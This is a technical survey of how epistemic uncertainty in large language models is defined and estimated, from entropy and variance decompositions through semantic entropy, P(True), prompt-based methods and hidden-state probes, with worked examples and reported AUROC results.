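# Gradient-Free and Gradient-Based Estimates of Epistemic Uncertainty in Large Language Models

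## What epistemic uncertainty is and what access each estimate needs

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. Those probabilities can spread over many continuations either because the question has several good answers or because the training text held too little about the subject for the model to settle on one. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure this uncertainty and distinguish its sources. Researchers use it with language models mainly to detect hallucinations, which are plausible answers that are false or unsupported by the given context.

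Total uncertainty has two sources, usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns. For example, even a perfectly informed model that is asked to name a French city has no reason to prefer Lyon to Lille. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that has to work in a language with few written resources.

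The line between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, depends on the model the analyst has chosen. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, give the example of a coin toss, which is the standard case of pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

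### The two standard decompositions

Ordinary training produces one setting of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into probabilities over answers. Other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics considers all possible settings and weights each by how plausible it is given the data. This weighting is called the posterior. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the settings' answer probabilities, weighted by the posterior. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of this averaged prediction, and epistemic uncertainty is how much the predictions of the plausible settings differ from one another. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows, and in the limit these differences vanish.

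The most common way to put numbers on this uses entropy. For a prediction that gives answer y the probability p(y), the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and for two equally likely answers it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with the natural logarithm; the same quantity is 1 bit). Write p_θ for the prediction under parameters θ, p̄ for the prediction averaged over the posterior, and E for an average over the posterior. Then

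H(p̄) = E[H(p_θ)] + I(y; θ).

The left side is total uncertainty. The expected entropy E[H(p_θ)] is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the right parameters, so it represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I(y; θ), is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and it represents the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the answer that comes from knowing the parameters. It also equals the average divergence of each plausible model's prediction from the averaged prediction, so it measures how much the models disagree. When a few trained models replace the full posterior, each E becomes a mean over those models.

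The other decomposition uses variance and takes one answer at a time. Whether that answer comes up is a yes-or-no event, a Bernoulli variable, with probability p_θ under parameters θ. The law of total variance gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p_θ(1 − p_θ)] + Var(p_θ).

The expected Bernoulli variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the probability across parameter settings is the epistemic part. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed variance as an alternative to the entropy measures. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) derive both decompositions by treating epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss a forecaster expects from not knowing the true probability. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy decomposition, and squared error gives the variance decomposition.

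### Two models and two answers

Suppose the posterior contains just two equally plausible models, and a question has two possible answers, A and B. In every row of the table, the averaged prediction is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is always 0.693 nats measured by entropy, or 0.25 measured by variance.

| Probability of A under each model | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) | Expected Bernoulli variance (aleatoric) | Variance across models (epistemic) |
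|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 |

When both models split their probability evenly between two answers, they agree completely, and all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. When each puts all its probability on a different answer, neither prediction is uncertain on its own, and the same 0.693 nats are all epistemic. Between these extremes, the entropy and variance decompositions give different epistemic shares. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the epistemic share is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance.

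If we ask only one of the two certain models the question a hundred times, all hundred answers are A and their entropy is zero. This accurately describes that model's own distribution, but it misses the disagreement with the other model, which nobody has sampled. Drawing a thousand more samples from the first model would not help. Anyone who works with a single trained language model is usually in this position. Sale and colleagues write that a prediction from one model "cannot, by design, represent" epistemic uncertainty. In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a learner with one predictive distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty by definition.

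The opposite reading is also unjustified. If a single model's samples split evenly between A and B, their entropy of 0.693 nats describes only that model, and we cannot tell from the samples whether other plausible models would split the same way. Even with samples from both models, we have to record which model gave each answer, because the pooled answers look the same in the first and last rows of the table.

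Sampled answers may still carry information about missing knowledge, because a gap in the training data often leaves the model's distribution over answers spread out. This is an empirical regularity that doesn't follow from the definitions, so it needs to be tested case by case.

### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses when it should measure ignorance. If a learner considers every probability of A between 0 and 1 equally plausible, its epistemic uncertainty should be at its highest, because statisticians commonly use this uniform distribution to represent knowing nothing. Yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits (0.19 nats), and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches the full 1 bit for the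 two certain models, although a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two fixed rules surely knows something.

How damaging this is depends on what one means by "epistemic". If it means disagreement among plausible parameter settings, conflict is the right thing to measure. Wimmer and colleagues themselves grant that the number makes mathematical sense, because a single observed answer would settle which of the two certain models is correct. The premise that the measure must reach its maximum at the uniform distribution is also controversial in statistics and decision theory, as Sale and colleagues concede.

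Another complaint is that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift together, even if their spread stays the same. If two models give A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.020 nats. If both probabilities rise by 0.4, to 0.8 and 1, it becomes 0.075 nats, although the variance across the models is still 0.01. For small spreads, mutual information is roughly Var(p_θ) / (2p̄(1 − p̄)), so the same variance gives a larger value when the mean p̄ is near 0 or 1.

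Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fall when the plausible predictions spread out around an unchanged average, but this looks mistaken. Entropy is concave, so such a spread cannot raise the expected entropy. The total entropy does not change, so mutual information cannot fall. Their example compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5. According to a later theorem by Sale and colleagues, the label-wise entropy measure satisfies the requirement.

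They have deeper doubts about adding the two parts together. Before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the possible answers are equally likely. The computed aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate of the true one, and it changes as the learner gains knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available data and found that in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although more data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

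The same confusion arises with language models. Suppose a model's training text never gave a certain chemist's year of birth, and the model spreads its probability over forty possible years. In everyday terms this is ignorance, and one more document would remove it. But if every plausible parameter setting spreads its probability over the same forty years, both decompositions count all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

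Using variance resolves some of these objections. Its epistemic part does not change under a shift, but it too fails to peak at the uniform distribution, where it is 1/12, or about 0.083, against 0.25 for the two certain models. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt the variance version because, they say, it escapes the violations Wimmer and colleagues describe. That claim is too strong, since the theorem by Sale and colleagues establishes the maximum under ignorance only for total variance. The choice may matter little in practice. With ensembles of five image classifiers, Sale and colleagues found that the two epistemic measures were about equally good at detecting images from a different dataset. But *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that the two match loosely when each model's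 prediction is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width, and diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails.

### Levels of access

Both decompositions assume a fixed list of answers and a set of plausible models. A language model's answers are open-ended strings, so "Lyon" and "The city is Lyon" count as different outcomes unless someone merges them. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning before computing their entropy. There is also normally only one model, and what an estimate can use instead of a set of models depends on how much of that model the user can access.

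Kang and colleagues distinguish black-box access (only the text), gray-box access (some internal signals, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (everything inside the model). Their white-box category is too coarse for separating gradient-free from gradient-based estimates, because it covers both activations and gradients. Reading activations takes only a forward pass, which turns a question into an output. Finding the gradient also takes a backward pass, which works back from the output through the same layers to calculate how much the output would change with a small change in each parameter.

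| Access | What the user obtains | Example of a score | Backward pass through the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sampled answers and the model's comments on them | Agreement among samples; a stated confidence from 0 to 100 | None |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token | Average log-probability of the answer; P(True) | None |
| Hidden states | The activation vectors of a layer | The output of a probe | None |
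| Backward pass | The gradient for a given question and answer | Squared gradient norm | When scoring |
| Further training | Several plausible models | Disagreement among the models | Beforehand |

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when the prompt asks whether its own answer is correct. Kang and colleagues list it as a black-box method, but a user who receives only text would have to approximate that probability by asking many times. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of activations that a layer computes at one token position. Fitting a probe usually requires gradients of the classifier but not of the language model, which only runs forward and stays fixed, so probes count as gradient-free. They need labelled examples. Other scores at this level of access measure how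 far a hidden state lies from those of the training inputs. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) describes these scores as assigning high epistemic uncertainty to inputs that are far from the training set or in regions where training examples are sparse. They therefore require some of the training data or a substitute for it.

"Gradient-based" covers two cases that place very different demands on the user. In one, computing the uncertainty score itself requires a gradient. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Wang and Ji (2024) used a single trained image classifier, without its training data, and scored each image by how sensitive the output was to the parameters. They argue that a small random change to the parameters imitates a draw from the posterior, and that the gradient approximates the effect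 of such a change. Their proof assumes unlimited training data, which is awkward because unlimited data would leave no epistemic uncertainty to measure, and they admit that the condition is hard to meet. Grünefeld and colleagues apply the approach to language models using the squared gradient norm, which is the squared length of the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the parameters.

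In the other case, gradients are used earlier, to train or fit several plausible models. The best-known example is the deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Gillis and Trappenberg class its members as "trained, deterministic at inference". After training, an ensemble needs no backward pass. Each member runs forward on the question, and the user compares the predictions. Every member must be trained and stored, which is why, as Wimmer and colleagues report, ensembles tend to stop at five to ten networks, a small sample of the plausible ones.

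Two older methods try to avoid training from scratch. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped posterior around one trained model, using the curvature of its training loss. Computing that curvature requires the training data, which Grünefeld and colleagues note is typically unavailable even for ostensibly open language models. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at scoring time and records how the output varies. It uses only forward passes, but the model must have been trained with dropout, and the four language models Grünefeld and colleagues tested were not.

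### How researchers compare the scores

The most common test is whether an uncertainty score is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The result also depends on how the answers are marked. Kang and colleagues point out that exact string matching rejects correct paraphrases, and that a second language model used as a judge has its own biases.

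Spearman correlation compares two scores with each other and ignores correctness. It is the correlation between the rankings of the questions under each score, and it runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (the same order). Two scores can have the same AUROC but a low Spearman correlation if they are high on different errors. If a network is small enough, researchers can sample its posterior and compute a Bayesian reference score. The correlation with this reference measures how well another score reproduces the order of the true epistemic uncertainties, but not their size.

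The two-model example suggests that tests against correctness do not inherently target epistemic uncertainty, although Kang and colleagues hold that they do. If both models are certain of the same false answer, they do not disagree, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero even though the answer is wrong. And if a question has two valid answers but the answer key lists only one, a model can be marked wrong because of aleatoric uncertainty alone. An estimate may therefore detect errors well but measure Bayesian epistemic uncertainty poorly, or the reverse.

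These comparisons repeatedly use two question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TriviaQA tests factual recall. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so a model may give a popular false answer instead of the true one.

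## Estimates from sampled answers

A user who sees only a model's text can estimate the model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the formula and tested it on more models.

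### Computing semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from a single model, changing only the random seed. Semantic entropy depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and their entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.224 nats. Semantic entropy therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings. In the experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, a temperature of 0.5 worked best. Lower values gave too little variety, and higher values made the answers less accurate.

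The next step is to group answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Munich" entails "She was born in Germany", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. The comparison includes the question because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but in reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Entailment can be judged by a suitably prompted general language model or by a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

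To save work, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This is safe if two answers that each mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, point out that a trained classifier's judgements need not satisfy this condition. When they don't, the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

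Finally, the user computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1933 and one means 1930. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, and ln 10, or about 2.303, if each gave a different year. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "1932" would also score 2.303.

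This count-based version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. The probability-weighted version also uses the probability of each sampled answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the different wordings in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the six answers of 1932 used two wordings with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, the three answers of 1933 shared one wording with a probability of 0.20, and the answer of 1930 had a probability of 0.02. The rescaled totals are 0.694, 0.278 and 0.028, and the entropy is 0.709 nats. The count-based value was higher because an answer the model rarely gives happened to appear once in ten samples.

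An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below 1, so long answers have low probabilities. To correct for length, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the product. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. They also state that the count-based version converges to the weighted one as samples accumulate. With the correction it may not, because the group totals are no longer the probabilities with which the model produces each meaning.

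A more basic problem with the estimator in the 2023 paper is that it gave every group the same weight when averaging −ln p. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.204 nats, although the entropy is 0.325. Kuhn and colleagues incorrectly describe the estimator as unbiased. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability.

Small samples also cause errors. A meaning with a probability of 10% is missing from 35% of sets of ten answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, the Good–Turing correction, which estimates the number of possible meanings as KN/(N − n₁), where K is the number of groups found, N the number of answers and n₁ the number of groups with a single member. For the bridge, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train probes to predict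 semantic entropy from hidden states.

### Why one model's samples can reveal missing knowledge

The way language models are trained connects this definition to knowledge. The training loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose that, given what the model has learned, the bridge is equally likely to have opened in 1932 or 1933. Splitting the probability evenly gives an average loss of 0.693 nats. Putting 0.99 on one year and 0.01 on the other gives 2.308 nats, because the added loss when the second year is correct outweighs the saving when the first is. Training therefore favours spreading probability across the possible answers when the model has not learned which is correct.

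When this works well, the model is calibrated, so about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports good calibration on multiple-choice questions in models with up to 52 billion parameters, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Larger models were better calibrated. Models further trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, but a simple change of temperature largely fixed this. The argument from the training objective is therefore weaker for chat models than for models trained only to predict text.

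Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

To read the spread of answers as epistemic uncertainty, we also have to assume that the question has exactly one correct answer. The true distribution over answers then has zero entropy and contributes no aleatoric uncertainty, so any spread must come from something the model has not learned. The assumption fails for ambiguous questions and for prompts like "Name a French city", where valid answers alone can produce a high score. Farquhar and colleagues do not make this assumption, and they state that their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

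Semantic entropy can differ from Bayesian epistemic uncertainty even when a question has one correct answer. For the chemist with forty equally likely years of birth, semantic entropy is ln 40, or 3.69 nats, even if all plausible parameter settings give this same distribution and the mutual information is therefore zero. Semantic entropy reflects ignorance in the everyday sense, which is what a user would want to know about here.

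Tests support the link between spread and error. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from versions of OPT, an openly available language model, with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers formed an average of 3.89 groups when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and the number of groups alone had one of 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues later tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biomedicine, web searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, and its count-based version performed about as well. Entropy computed without grouping averaged 0.691.

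### P(True)

P(True) also starts from a sampled answer, which the user puts back into a prompt for the model to judge. The prompt can list other sampled answers as alternatives. Kadavath and colleagues found that this improved the model's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues used such a list and added up to 20 solved examples with correct labels, so their version needs labelled data but no training.

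P(True) is calculated for one proposed answer, rather than for the question as a whole like semantic entropy. In the bridge example, the semantic entropy is 0.898 whichever year is correct, while P(True) might be 0.7 for 1932 and 0.2 for 1933. The P(True) values for different answers do not have to sum to 1. If the question is "Name a French city", both Lyon and Lille can have a P(True) close to 1, so several valid answers don't necessarily raise the uncertainty. P(True) can also, in principle, be low for an answer that the model gives every time.

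In practice this last advantage may be small. Kadavath and colleagues report that models tend to find their own samples plausible, which makes the task harder. If all the samples agree, listing them gives the model no alternatives that could cast doubt on the answer. Like any score from a single model, P(True) also doesn't measure whether other plausible models would agree.

P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698 across the 30 combinations that Farquhar and colleagues tested, well below semantic entropy, but it improved with model size. They also compared the two methods on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Semantic entropy was better overall, and P(True) was slightly better only when the system discarded at least the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

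A related score, the confidence a model states when asked, has done better than semantic entropy on some tasks. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 200 questions people had typed into Google. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.638 for semantic entropy. On 200 mathematical word problems, semantic entropy did better, at 0.882 against 0.581.

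### Changing the prompt to separate the two parts

Semantic entropy and P(True) do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Two other methods try to do so without a second set of parameters, by varying the prompt and examining how the answers change.

Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which asks a question again with an earlier answer included in the prompt. Multiplying the probability of the first answer, Y₁, by the probability of the second, Y₂, given a prompt that contains Y₁, yields a joint distribution. The score is the mutual information I(Y₁; Y₂), which is zero if the first answer has no influence on the second. According to Wang and Holmes, the premise behind methods of this type is that a system with complete confidence in its distribution over answers should give a second answer that is independent of the first, whereas a system whose uncertainty is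 entirely epistemic should repeat the first, because one answer would supply all the information it lacked.

In the two-model example, this can closely match the Bayesian quantity. Suppose the language model treats the first answer as evidence and updates the plausibility of its two possible models by Bayes' rule. If the first model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, then seeing A raises the plausibility of the first model from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the second answer is A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

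| Probability of A under each model | Mutual information with the parameters | Probability that the second answer repeats the first | Mutual information between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.82 | 0.222 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |

The last column never exceeds the second because one answer cannot carry more information than the parameters. Wang and Holmes derive the same pattern for a wider family of measures, in which a limited number of extra answers gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. The bound is exact when the uncertainty is fully aleatoric or fully epistemic.

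This approach assumes that the language model treats its own earlier answer as evidence, which it may not do. Language models often copy text from the prompt, which would make the second answer depend on the first even when there is nothing to learn from it. They may also avoid repetition. Suppose a model is equally likely to name Lyon or Lille, and always names the other city when the prompt already contains one. The mutual information is then 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers, although all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Conversely, if a model ignores the earlier answer, the mutual information is zero even if the model is guessing among forty birth years.

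*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to programming, with three samples per problem and prompts that go two answers deep. It groups programs that behave alike and uses the model's reported probabilities, because treating all samples as equally likely would lose the information that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The paper treats zero mutual information as a sign that the code is probably correct. This inference depends on how models tend to behave, because a model that always produces the same faulty program also scores zero.

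Input clarification, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, works on the aleatoric part instead. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States and another France. The user then collects answers under each clarification C and splits the entropy of the averaged distribution:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + E[H(Y | C)].

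This has the same form as the Bayesian decomposition, but here disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the entropy that remains once the question is clear counts as epistemic. Suppose a question about a president could refer to either of two countries with equal probability. If the model gives a different name with certainty for each country, the total entropy of 0.693 nats is all aleatoric. If it instead assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two names whichever country is specified, the entropy is all epistemic.

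The premise is that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. This fails for "Name a French city", which is a clear request with many good answers. The method would count the spread of those answers as missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term departs from the usual definition, and they focus on the aleatoric one.

The method also needs clarifications that capture the real ambiguity. Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked ambiguous questions and wrote out the possible readings. The aleatoric score identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717 using clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.898 using the annotators' own. Much of the shortfall therefore came from ambiguities that GPT-4 had missed. Any missed ambiguity stays in the remaining entropy and inflates the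 epistemic estimate.

Semantic entropy scored only 0.549 on this task, which is unsurprising because it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues also tried to imitate an ensemble by giving one model five different sets of worked examples. The aleatoric part of that decomposition scored 0.536, close to chance, so changing the examples in a prompt appears to be a poor substitute for changing the model's parameters.

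### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Every score that groups answers depends on the test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, and some answers gave only the year 1998 while others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. Their test put these answers in separate groups, so the entropy wrongly indicated a confabulation. Wang and Holmes describe a more general problem, in which a model is certain of an answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of the full responses then entail one another, so semantic entropy is high even though the model is certain of the answer.

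*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses graded similarity instead of an all-or-nothing decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. It puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 0.693 nats when the answers are unrelated (s = 0), 0.325 when s is 0.8, and zero when they are equivalent (s = 1). Two answers that give a year and a full date would thus add some uncertainty, but less than two that give conflicting years. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

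However, better formulas cannot fix bad similarity judgements. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) examined the usual similarity tests on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When two correct answers differed greatly in length, as in "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", NLI models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a text into a vector representing its content, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which the second answer was a copy of the first with the key fact changed.

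Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for this comparison. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a set of factual questions and had a second language model mark each one correct or incorrect. Training moved the vectors of correct answers to the same question together, because those answers must agree on the fact, and moved the vectors of correct and incorrect answers apart. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, and two answers count as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.5. As with a probe, only training the encoder requires gradients, so the score still counts as gradient-free.

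They then used this encoder in seven existing scores and ran each on 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them involving images. The encoder improved 120 of the 126 results. The best existing score had a mean AUROC of 0.68, and the best new one had 0.76. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and on TriviaQA from 0.577 to 0.840. The test also became about thirty times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once, whereas an NLI model must process every pair of answers.

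The gains are consistent, which is good evidence that the equivalence test had been limiting these scores, but their size depends on the baseline. Hoche and colleagues replaced NLI models in the semantic entropy scores, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had chosen GPT-3.5 as the judge because it agreed well with human raters. Kuhn and colleagues had also found their NLI model 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA when they checked 300 answers by hand. The results may differ because the newer study's models produced answers of more varied length.

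The encoder appears to have learned to recognise equivalent answers rather than correct ones. Every matching pair in its training data was correct, but Hoche and colleagues report that it also groups identical false answers.

### Wrong answers that never change

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, even with a perfect equivalence test. If all ten answers to the bridge question are 1930, the semantic entropy is zero whether or not the bridge opened in 1930. A misconception common in the training text or a systematic mistake in reasoning can cause such errors, which Farquhar and colleagues exclude from what their method is meant to detect. The prompt-based methods also offer little protection, since a model scores zero on them if it keeps its answer whichever earlier answer or clarification the prompt includes.

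These errors are much more common in some tasks than in others. Pawar and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of up to 200 questions each. Among questions where the model hallucinated, all the sampled answers formed a single group 39% of the time in AmbigQA and 99% of the time in a set of financial summaries with deliberately similar names and figures. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.481 to 0.624 across the seven sets.

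The higher percentages probably overstate how often the model repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of general-purpose text vectors, with a threshold of 0.90 for the financial summaries. Hoche and colleagues found that this type of test can give contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, so some groups may have contained answers with different figures. The graded scores support this. On the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, an entropy computed from the ungrouped similarities had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, so the sampled answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping discarded.

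Token probabilities can help when the sampled answers agree in meaning, because a model may assign a relatively low probability to a digit and still produce the same answer in all ten samples. Among questions where all the samples agreed, Pawar and colleagues found higher median token uncertainty for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven sets. But 21% to 56% of those hallucinations, depending on the set, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer, so neither the samples nor the token probabilities indicated an error.

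## Estimates from hidden states

Even when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample and assigns it high token probabilities, its hidden states may differ from those that accompany correct answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes four points in the computation where a user can look for uncertainty. These are the updates that parts of the network add to a running vector at each layer, the hidden state those updates add up to, the token probabilities determined by the final hidden state, and the distribution over meanings produced by grouping outputs by meaning. Each stage is determined by the one before it, so it can lose information but not add any. Liang and colleagues therefore rank the updates as the most informative and the meanings as the least.

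They illustrate this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematical question, its sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so semantic entropy is low, but the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the answers share one stance but the token probabilities spread over many phrasings, so the answers' meanings are more useful than the token probabilities for estimating uncertainty.

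More information does not guarantee a better estimate, because someone still has to extract the relevant part, often with labelled examples. All four points belong to one fixed model, so none of them directly shows disagreement among plausible models. Under some assumptions, however, the distance of a hidden state from those of the training data equals a Bayesian variance for the last layer. Liang and colleagues set aside the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which they say shifts with the point of observation.

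### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects answers marked correct or incorrect, runs each question and answer through the language model, and saves the hidden state h at one layer and one token position, often the last. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. If w · h + b is 2, for example, the probe gives the answer a 0.88 probability of being correct. The uncertainty score is 1 − p. The researcher then computes the AUROC on new questions. Answers to the same question must all be in the training data or all in the test data, because otherwise the probe could score better on test questions just because it was trained on them.

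In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an even simpler rule works about as well. They projected the hidden states onto a few directions chosen using the labels, averaged the projections of correct and incorrect answers separately, and classified each new answer by which average was closer. Across nine models, this and other simple geometric rules came within 0.02 of the trained probe's AUROC. The best number of directions was between two and eight. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC with all the data.

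They also tested whether the direction found by the probe affects the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of it to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B changed the hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points, which suggests that it does. In another test, they erased the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers, and detection fell to chance. This is weaker evidence, because a linear probe can hardly succeed without the information it uses.

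### What the labels make a probe measure

A probe most commonly learns to predict whether an answer is correct, but it can also learn to predict the semantic entropy of sampled answers to the question. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, as lightweight probes that approximate semantic entropy from internal states. Making their training labels requires sampling answers but no answer key, and the trained probe needs no samples.

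Another possible label is the distance between the model's prediction p and the prediction p* of a better-informed model, such as the same model with a relevant document in its prompt. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of this distance:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln(p*(y) / p(y)).

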